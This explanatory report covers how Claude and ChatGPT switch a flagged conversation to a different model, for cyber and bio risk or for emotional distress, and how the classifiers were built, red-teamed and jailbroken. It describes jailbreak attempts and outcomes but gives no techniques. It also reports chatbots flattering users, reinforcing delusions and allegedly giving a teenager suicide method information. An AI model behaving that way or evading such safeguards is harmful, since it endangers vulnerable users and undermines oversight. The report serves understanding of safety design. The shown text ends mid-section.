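# Switching an AI assistant to another model when a message is flagged

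## What happens when a flagged message changes the model

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer several large language models in their AI assistants, Claude and ChatGPT. The models differ in ability, speed and price, and a conversation begins with the one the user has chosen or the app's default. Both companies run automatic safety checks on their traffic. When a check flags a message that may fall in a restricted area, the product can have a different model write the answer. Anthropic calls this a "fallback" when the second model is less capable, and OpenAI calls it "rerouting". In this report, "switch" covers both. The "requested model" is the one the user or developer chose, and the "receiving model" is the one that answers in its place.

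OpenAI started testing model switching for emotional conversations in September 2025 and introduced it for cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic built it into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and into the models that followed.

### A web page with exploit code in it

This example is invented, but each step follows the procedure in Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Someone selects Claude Fable 5.2 and asks why a server at work has been crashing since its last update. Fable searches the web and opens several pages. One is a security researcher's write-up of a flaw in the server software, and it contains exploit code, a short program that uses the flaw to break in.

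Anthropic checks every request to Fable with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a conversation and decide whether to flag it. The classifier for offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits and malware, flags this request, which blocks Fable from answering. The app then reruns the request in the same conversation on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Opus gets the question, but not necessarily everything Fable had worked out by then. The app shows a notice of the change and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

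The model picker, the menu where the person chose Fable, switches to Opus and stays there for the rest of the conversation, so Opus also answers unrelated questions, such as how to word an email to colleagues. The person can select Fable again at any time, but the same classifiers may flag the original request again while it is still part of the conversation.

Text the user has never seen can cause a switch, even if nothing they typed had to do with an attack, because the classifiers check whatever the model reads. Anthropic lists web search results, files, memory (what Claude retains from earlier conversations) and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. This matters more the longer Claude works by itself, since a model that spends hours opening pages and files reads a lot of text that no person has looked at. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that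 the classifiers also check what the model writes, so a flag can come partway through a reply.

Cybersecurity is one of several restricted areas, and the model that takes over depends on the area. Flagged requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. So do requests in a narrow set of tasks for building frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training one across many machines. The classifier blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and no other model takes over.

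Most people will rarely see the model change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback. That figure is from June 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since. It is also an average over all users, and Anthropic warns on the help page that people who use Fable for even routine cybersecurity work should expect high fallback rates.

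Users of Anthropic's apps have one control over this process, a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". It turns on the first time a user selects a Fable model and stays on until the user turns it off. While it is on, the app switches a flagged request to a less capable model automatically. With the setting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable again or send the same message to a less capable model. The classifiers run and block flagged requests to Fable whether the setting is on or off.

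According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's safety and capability tests, a flagged request in the API (the interface other software uses to call the model) fails by default instead of switching to another model. The developer receives a category showing why the request failed, and can set up a fallback in advance. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and can't be turned off. The notice and the label are features of Anthropic's own apps. In Cursor, a code editor from another company, the editor kept showing Fable 5 after a switch, and Opus appeared only in the usage and billing breakdown, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*.

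### Refusals, routers and server errors

Several other events resemble a switch. The closest is a refusal, which can come from the model or from a classifier. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. A classifier can also stop a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the company's API returns the same stop signal, "refusal", in both cases. A separate field identifies the classifier if there was one. Only a classifier's refusal can start a fallback; if Fable itself declines, the conversation stays with Fable. A switch on Claude therefore begins as a refusal, which app users mostly never see because another model's answer replaces it.

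Products also change models for reasons unrelated to suspected harm, such as difficulty and cost. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was a system of several models with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests in the prompt, such as "think hard about this", as factors in the choice. Once a user reaches the usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared safety switching to this kind of routing in a statement that Willison (2025) republished, writing that sending a sensitive message to another model was similar to sending a hard one to a reasoning model. A ChatGPT user who gets a slower and more deliberate reply than usual may have no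 easy way to know whether the message was routed because it was sensitive or because it was hard.

A technical fault does not make Anthropic's API switch models. Software that depends on a language model often has a second model in reserve for when the first is down, and engineers commonly call that a fallback too. But if the requested model is overloaded, returns a server error or has hit a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer may send), the API passes the error back to the developer and tries no other model, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A fault can still prevent a switch after a message is flagged. If the receiving model is overloaded, the API skips the second attempt and returns the refusal, so a request that Opus would have answered at a quieter time may get no answer.

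### Message, conversation, account

The effect of a flag depends on what it applies to. For emotional topics, Turley said ChatGPT routes each message separately and changes the model only temporarily, so a later message on another subject goes back to the default model.

On Claude, a flag on one request switches the model for the whole conversation. The apps do this through the model picker. The API uses sticky routing, which means that once a conversation has fallen back, later turns go to the receiving model without trying the requested one first. Anthropic gives cost as the reason, since the requested model would predictably decline each turn again. The API keeps the decision for about an hour, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee this and warns developers that the requested model may be used again at any time.

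The widest measures apply to a whole account, and users are least likely to connect these with anything in the current chat. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its cybersecurity checks worked largely at this level. A user whose traffic looked suspicious could lose access to the model and regain it by joining a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to check single requests instead in most cases, but the company still uses account-level measures. For GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI says that many potentially risky requests in a short time can lead to extra checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The user may then choose to retry on a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. In the API, OpenAI says,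 customers whose suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds a set threshold can temporarily lose access to the models, and their requests then return an error. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company considers "account trust signals" as it refines the classifiers on its Opus models.

A safety judgement can draw on evidence from before the message or conversation it affects. OpenAI keeps "safety summaries" for ChatGPT, which are short notes on earlier signs of serious danger. It stores them for a limited time so that a later conversation does not look harmless because context is missing. Two people can therefore get different treatment when they send the same sentence.

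### The models

Anthropic's most capable tier of models is the Mythos class, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Fable has the additional classifiers and is open to everyone, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* continues this arrangement for the November 2026 version, and security teams can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has since moved to its GPT-6 models, but the table lists the older models on which it introduced switching.

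| Model | Capability | Who can use it | Part in switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable (5, 5.1, 5.2) | Mythos class; 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work | Everyone, with classifiers | Requested model; flagged requests go to Opus |
| Claude Mythos (5, 5.1, 5.2) | Mythos class; Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 | Vetted users only | The route to abilities that Fable's classifiers block |
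| Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | One tier below Mythos; 5.5 is the newest | Everyone | Receiving model for Fable; 5 and 5.5 also have switches of their own |
| Claude Sonnet (5, 5.5) | Cheaper tier; Sonnet 5 comes close to Opus 4.8 | Everyone | Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5 |
| GPT-4o | Older ChatGPT model, from before GPT-5 | General release | Requested model in the disputes over emotional conversations |
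| GPT-5 | Successor to GPT-4o, with fast and reasoning versions | General release | Receiving model for sensitive conversations |
| GPT-5.2 | Less capable than GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity | General release | Receiving model for suspicious cybersecurity traffic |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | First OpenAI model with a "high" cybersecurity rating | General release; trusted access for high-risk security work | Requested model; flagged traffic goes to GPT-5.2 |

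A model can receive flagged requests from one model and have its own flagged requests sent to another. Opus 5 receives Fable's flagged biology requests, but if a user selects Opus 5 and asks it to generate an exploit, the request may be passed down to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8's safety systems also block the request, the user gets no answer.

### Less capable or more careful

Developers switch models for two opposing reasons. One is that the requested model is too capable. Anthropic worries that Mythos-class models could provide uplift, meaning help with causing harm that a person could not have got from other sources. A weaker model can provide less uplift, so it can still answer a flagged request. OpenAI sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to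 reach "high" for cybersecurity on the preparedness framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities.

The other reason for switching is that the requested model may not be careful enough. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. According to the passage quoted on Reece's blog (2025), this would happen whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI expected the receiving model to give the better answer. A mistaken flag therefore does different damage in each case. The person with the crashing server gets a weaker model for a hard technical problem. Someone who writes a sad message to GPT-4o but is in no danger gets a model they did not ask for, though OpenAI considers it an improvement.

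In both cases, users can no longer tell from the name at the top of the conversation which model will write the next reply. Anthropic already allows for this in its testing, and the system card reports some results for Mythos 5 without safeguards and others for Fable 5 with them, depending on what each test was meant to find out. A switch partway through a conversation may make the assistant harder to predict for a user who has learned how one model behaves, harder to test for a developer and harder to monitor for a safety team.

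## The case for handing dangerous requests to a less capable model

Anthropic's case for switching compares Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse it. Fable 5 could add to the danger only where it could do something harmful that Opus 4.8 could not. If Anthropic can recognise requests for that kind of help and send them to Opus 4.8, attackers can do roughly what they could before the release, while everyone else gets a better model for the rest of their work.

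### What the stronger model adds

Anthropic measured the difference in cybersecurity by testing Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra classifiers, against Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. The two were fairly close at triggering known flaws. On CyberGym, where a model gets a rough description of a weakness in open-source software and has to reproduce it, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. Mythos 5 was much better at turning a flaw into an attack. In a test built around the Firefox browser, each model received a set of known crashes and had to write an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 22. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely went on to run its own code.

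Anthropic could also have kept that ability from attackers by limiting who could use the model, as it had done two months earlier. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic recalls saying in April that it hoped to release models of this strength to everyone once its safeguards were good enough. Without the classifiers on Fable 5, the public would probably have had no access to a Mythos-class model.

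A switch also spares people a refusal. Much of the work that the classifiers flag is dual-use, which means the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. A security analyst taking apart a piece of malware and a criminal improving one may send nearly the same message. Blocking both would leave the analyst without help, whereas a switch lets Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable, answer them. The criminal then gets no help that wasn't already available before Fable's release. A fallback also lets Anthropic flag more messages, because each mistaken flag does less harm to the person affected. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch too much at launch so that it could release Fable sooner.

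Opus 4.8 isn't harmless, but this argument doesn't require it to be. On ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, it reached 40% of the available milestones, about half of Mythos 5's 78%. Anthropic claims only that an answer from Opus adds nothing to what attackers could already get. The problem is that this standard loosens each time a stronger model becomes generally available, because attackers can then already get more help.

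In biology, Anthropic relies more on judgement. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the first threshold and judges that it falls short of the second, though it says this is much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the unrestricted model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

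An Anthropic experiment shows why a short list of forbidden topics no longer seemed enough. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. It checked the predictions against unpublished data held by Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, even though they had not been trained for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions on its models, but for Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

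That decision hurts the people with the most to gain. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, while a biologist who chose Fable would mostly have received answers from Opus. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology checks and let Fable give healthcare professionals more support on clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

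The limit on building frontier language models has a different basis, because a well-designed training cluster doesn't directly hurt anyone. Anthropic worries that Fable could speed up other developers whose models carry similar risks without similar safeguards, though it says it is unsure how severe this risk is. It also has a commercial interest in the limit. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and in one heading of the system card it calls these measures "competitive use safeguards". The argument from extra capability is harder to check here than in cybersecurity, because the harm depends on what another company does with the help.

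### A probe, then a classifier

Anthropic can withhold just the dangerous part of Fable's ability if it can identify the dangerous requests. For cybersecurity, it identifies them in two stages.

As Fable processes a conversation, it produces activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A probe checks these numbers for signs of cyber misuse. Fable computes them anyway, so the probe adds little computation and Anthropic can run it on all traffic. Most conversations go no further. When the probe finds something suspicious, a second stage reads the conversation itself, using a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Opus 5 has the same two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

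The probe can tolerate more false alarms than the classifier can. The classifier checks only what the probe flags, so a false alarm by the probe leads only to a second check, while nothing later in the process can correct a miss. It therefore makes sense to make the probe over-sensitive and leave the fine distinctions to the classifier. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes a probe that escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity, including a great deal of harmless work.

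Anthropic started building the training data for its cyber classifiers with exchanges that broke its rules. It altered and extended these to resemble the jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) that concerned it most. Automated attackers inside the company then generated new attacks, which Anthropic added over repeated rounds. It gave more weight to long tasks in which a model works by itself with tools, because it considers those the route to widespread abuse.

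The design follows Anthropic's earlier "constitutional classifiers", which use a written set of rules to separate permitted from restricted content. Anthropic can change what is restricted by revising the rules and retraining the classifier. For the August change in biology, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert feedback before retraining, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

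In cybersecurity, the current rules depend partly on whether a technique helps attackers or defenders more. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. Anthropic blocks requests to look for them in compiled programs because attackers more often have to work from those, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine them. At launch, Fable 5 was not allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code either.

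### Where each request goes

At launch, Opus 4.8 received all of Fable's fallbacks, but Anthropic now routes them by subject. The table gives the receiving model for each combination.

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier AI development | Extraction of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, after a change that month | Opus 4.8, for suspected distillation |
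| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, current | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no switch |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked, no switch |

These are the routes in Anthropic's apps. The entry for AI development in June 2026 refers to the revised limit, which replaced a hidden one.

Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8 and better in general, but it is too capable in cybersecurity to receive flagged requests. When Anthropic gave it the Firefox test, it wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Sending flagged requests to Opus 5 would have given attackers a good part of the ability that Anthropic wanted to withhold. Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers for the same reason.

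In biology, Opus 5 can take requests that Fable 5 isn't allowed to answer. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for its Opus models, explains that Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at biology but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Its biology safeguards are therefore similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which send dual-use requests to Opus 5.

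Flagged virology questions to Fable show how the baseline moves. Opus 4.8 answered them in June, and Opus 5, a stronger model, answers them now. Whether this is safe depends on whether Anthropic is right that Opus 5's gains in biology don't extend to long research tasks. A model's ability to do open-ended research is harder to test than its ability to write a browser exploit.

Anthropic's concern about attempts to extract Claude's reasoning is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on large amounts of another model's output to copy its abilities. Such a copy could reach the public without the original's safeguards. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, but it now completely blocks attempts to expose the reasoning, including requests to repeat it word for word. A weaker model's answer is some help to someone with a technical problem, but it's hard to see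 what legitimate purpose it would serve for someone harvesting a model's reasoning. People can still ask Claude to explain why it did something or walk them through a piece of code.

### Twenty-seven turns before the flag

ExploitBench gives the most detailed evidence on how the cyber classifiers behave during a long task. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 milestones, from reaching the vulnerable code and making it crash to running any code the attacker likes. Each attempt can last 300 turns, where a turn is roughly one action by the model and its result. Anthropic ran five attempts on each vulnerability under each of two conditions, for a total of 410. In one condition, it prompted the model to continue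 if it stopped early.

Anthropic found that, with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 after an average of 27 turns, and it reports that they also fired consistently across its other cyber tests. From this it concludes that Fable 5 performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no uplift over it.

Anthropic deduces that Fable with fallback must match Opus on cyber work, because the classifiers catch that work and Opus then does it. The system card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable with fallback. The reasoning would be sound if the flag came on the first turn. At turn 27, however, the strongest model has already worked on the problem for some time, and its findings may still be in the conversation when Opus takes over. Opus could then do better than it would have done from the beginning.

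How much better depends on what happens in those early turns. One of the first jobs in the Firefox test is to work out which of the available crashes an attacker could use. That takes judgement, and a weaker model would benefit from having it done. But Opus 4.8 mostly fails later, when it has to turn partial control into a finished exploit, and a flag at turn 27 of a possible 300 probably comes before most of that work. The figures are much stronger evidence that the classifiers prevent Fable from completing exploits than that Fable adds nothing. Anthropic could test this by letting Opus continue from the point where the classifiers stopped Fable and comparing the results with those of Opus working alone. It reports no such test among the cyber results for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

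The average of 27 turns also doesn't show how the flags were spread. Most could have come around turn 27, or many could have come almost at once and some after a hundred turns, which would be more worrying. In the three attempts that the classifiers never flagged, Fable worked at full capability throughout.

Anthropic is more confident in its launch announcement, where it says the classifiers prevent Fable from making "any progress" on these tasks. In the tests behind that claim, Fable was set to stop when flagged, without handing over to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The claim is still hard to reconcile with 27 turns of work, unless Fable reached none of the early milestones in that time or Anthropic gave no credit for an attempt that ended in a flag.

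A late flag is defensible because harmful and legitimate work can look the same at first. ExploitBench starts with a patch and a vulnerable program, as a maintainer's ordinary work might, and the difference shows only as the work proceeds. 10a Labs, a security company that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of it had appeared. A classifier that fired at turn two would probably stop many more people who were fixing bugs. The classifiers don't always need many turns, though. Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests that another outside tester sent it about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection.

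The stakes have since grown, as Mythos 5.1 built complete exploits in 222 of its 410 ExploitBench attempts. Anthropic again reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fire consistently, but it gives no new count of flagged attempts. It adds a broader test of coverage, in which the classifiers caught nearly all the harmful examples.

### Attempts to break the classifiers

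ExploitBench measures what happens when nobody is trying to avoid a flag. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak that determined attackers might use. A task-specific jailbreak lets the model complete a particular cyber task, while a universal one works for most or all cyber tasks and could support harm on a much larger scale. Several groups tried to find either kind before launch.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
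|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions; later, some steps of longer attacks |
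| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

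Anthropic's headline figure of more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak comes almost entirely from the first row, where people attacked a different model. The classifier was the same, but a probe reads the activations of a particular model, so Anthropic had to train another probe for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the two systems similar but not identical. It also notes that participants could not automate attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

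The result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deserves more weight because its testers attacked Fable 5's final safeguards. Within hours, they had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It called the results interim and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long the attack took.

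After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the models returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. When it restored access, Anthropic maintained that Fable 5 offers attackers no unique abilities, since several imperfect safeguards together make it very difficult to misuse.

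The episode also showed that companies and governments had no shared way of saying how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1 that it considered critical on this scale. Outside confirmation would be stronger evidence, since Anthropic both wrote the scale and does the rating.

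Later tests on Fable 5.1 gave similar results to those before the first launch. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions the testers obtained one, but a less capable model supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If that is right, the switch worked as intended in those sessions. The sessions also show that an attacker can use more than one model. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, put 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 through an automated attacker and got useful information on two.

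Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but it doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can find and close them before anyone uses them at scale. Several of its other rules follow from this aim. It keeps all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests, and it pays bug bounties for reports of jailbreaks. In biology, distillation and AI development, it charges for flagged requests even if they produced no output, including honest requests flagged by mistake. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

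None of this helps if someone steals the model, because a stolen copy has no classifiers around it and no other model to switch to. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### The 2025 forerunner and OpenAI's version

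Anthropic tried a manual form of the same idea in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had filters for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a filter interrupted a conversation, Anthropic suggested continuing with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that posed less risk in those fields. The reasoning was the same as for Fable, but the user decided whether to switch.

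In February 2026, four months before Fable 5, OpenAI began automatically rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it could reroute a whole account, and the user had to pass an identity check to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. API customers got an error instead of an answer from another model.

The argument that only the dangerous capability needs withholding is weaker when a whole account is rerouted. A programmer who set off the checks with a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) would also lose the better model for designing a web page. But working at the account level lets OpenAI see behaviour over time. Someone may divide an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a check on single requests could miss the pattern. Anthropic has the same problem, which it addresses partly by keeping traffic for 30 days.

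For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave users more control over switches to a weaker model, though its checks can still cover a whole account. These rules may have changed with the GPT-6 models.

### Access for people with a reason to ask

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether the sender is a defender or an attacker, so trusted access programmes assess the sender instead. These programmes matter to the case for switching because the people who lose most from being switched to a less capable model are often those whose work would do the most good.

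OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Only the Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 at launch, and they received it without the cyber safeguards. For biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry classifiers. This version would keep the cyber classifiers, because credentials in biology don't justify removing them.

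Two programmes have since taken over much of this role. The Cyber Verification Program is for people with a legitimate defensive purpose, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations doing research. When Anthropic upgraded its models in November 2026, it invited organisations in both fields to apply for access to Mythos through these programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use some of Mythos's ability without access to the model itself, through Claude Security, which ran on Mythos 5.1 as of September. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, so the customer benefits from the stronger model without being able to direct it at someone else's system.

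The programmes do not cover every model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is not currently available in the Cyber Verification Program, although organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through it can have Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. The programmes also favour people backed by an institution. The life sciences programme verifies organisations, so a biologist working alone with a good reason to ask Fable about a virus may still get the answer from Opus 5.

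## The case for handing distressed users to a more careful model

When someone tells ChatGPT that strangers are putting thoughts into their head, the request is not dangerous, but the model can do harm by agreeing or by carrying on as though nothing were wrong. Anthropic switches exploit requests to a less capable model, but that would not help here. OpenAI wanted these messages to go to a model that would handle them better, and in September 2025 it argued that it already had such models.

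### Why a reasoning model

At the time, ChatGPT offered fast chat models such as GPT-4o alongside reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking and o3. GPT-4o had a poor record with vulnerable people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too agreeable, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The Decoder reported that the updated model even affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. In 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran simulated conversations with people in crisis and found that GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of those conversations.

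In its September announcement, OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. It linked this to a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about how they apply before it answers. Thinking first gives the model more opportunity to notice, for example, that a question about giving away a pet comes shortly after a remark about feeling hopeless.

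OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another of the company's methods, safe completions, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and responds cautiously to the rest. This matters in a crisis because refusing the whole request could leave someone alone when they have asked for help.

OpenAI concluded from this that the switch should override the person's choice of model. People usually choose a model for its speed or tone, perhaps weeks before they need help. That choice is weak evidence of which model they would want in a crisis, although many GPT-4o users objected strongly to losing that model even for a single reply.

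The announcement gives no figures for conversations with distressed people. Resistance to manipulation matters when someone tries to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, but it matters less when the model is comforting a frightened person. OpenAI assumed that a model that applies rules well in general would also apply them well to someone in despair, which was plausible but still needed testing.

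### From acute distress to emotional topics

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had given their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI's September 2 announcement of the rerouting doesn't mention the case. It presents the change as part of 120 days of work already under way, along with parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

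In late September, some users noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI's Nick Turley then confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. In a statement that Willison republished, Turley wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was answering only if the user asked.

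The Decoder read Turley's wording as an extension of the original plan, which mentioned acute distress. OpenAI had given acute distress as one example of a sensitive conversation and had never said the switch would be limited to it. But someone who read the September announcement would have expected the switch to apply to emergencies, while "emotional topics" also includes grief, a break-up or affection for the chatbot itself.

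Switching message by message works better for ordinary sadness than for a crisis. A person who has just written something alarming may follow it with "ok, thanks". Unless the router takes the earlier message into account, the careful model could answer only the alarming message, and GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was worried about, could handle the rest of the conversation.

### Two ways to ask for a summary

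The most detailed public evidence on what triggered the switch comes from one user's chats. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges in which the user had given GPT-5 a persona named Nexus. The app recorded which model wrote each reply, so Lex could identify the messages sent to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety".

The router left "Distil that last reply for me" with GPT-5 but sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model, though both messages asked for the same thing. It also sent the safety model a short message saying that something was welcome, and a question about how Nexus's view differed from that of the underlying language model. None of these messages shows any sign of distress. Users had requested GPT-5 in these exchanges, so the router was also affecting people who had not chosen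 an older model.

This shows that the switch sometimes acted on harmless messages, but not how often. The two messages in the only matched pair differ in both the praise and the persona's name, so either could explain the different outcomes. They also came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have reacted to something earlier. All 48 exchanges come from one pseudonymous user with one persona. Lex used another AI model, DeepSeek V3.1, to parse and analyse the data, and overstates the resulting evidence by calling it "irrefutable". A better test would send many such pairs in fresh conversations and change one feature at a time.

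Lex concludes that OpenAI was policing users' attachment to the model. Lex could not inspect the system, so this is a guess, but OpenAI's later publications make it less far-fetched. In October OpenAI named three areas it was working on: psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. A router built to detect unhealthy attachment might well flag warm words addressed to a persona. But OpenAI's definition is much narrower. It describes exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so thanking a chatbot for a summary falls far outside it.

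A broad trigger is easier to defend when the receiving model is at least as good as the requested one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI says that because such messages are so rare, its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If a mistaken switch only gives the user a slightly different reply, while a missed crisis could end in a death, the system should lean towards switching. The argument is weaker for people who think the other model's replies are worse, particularly if they chose the first model for its conversational style.

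### The fast model catches up

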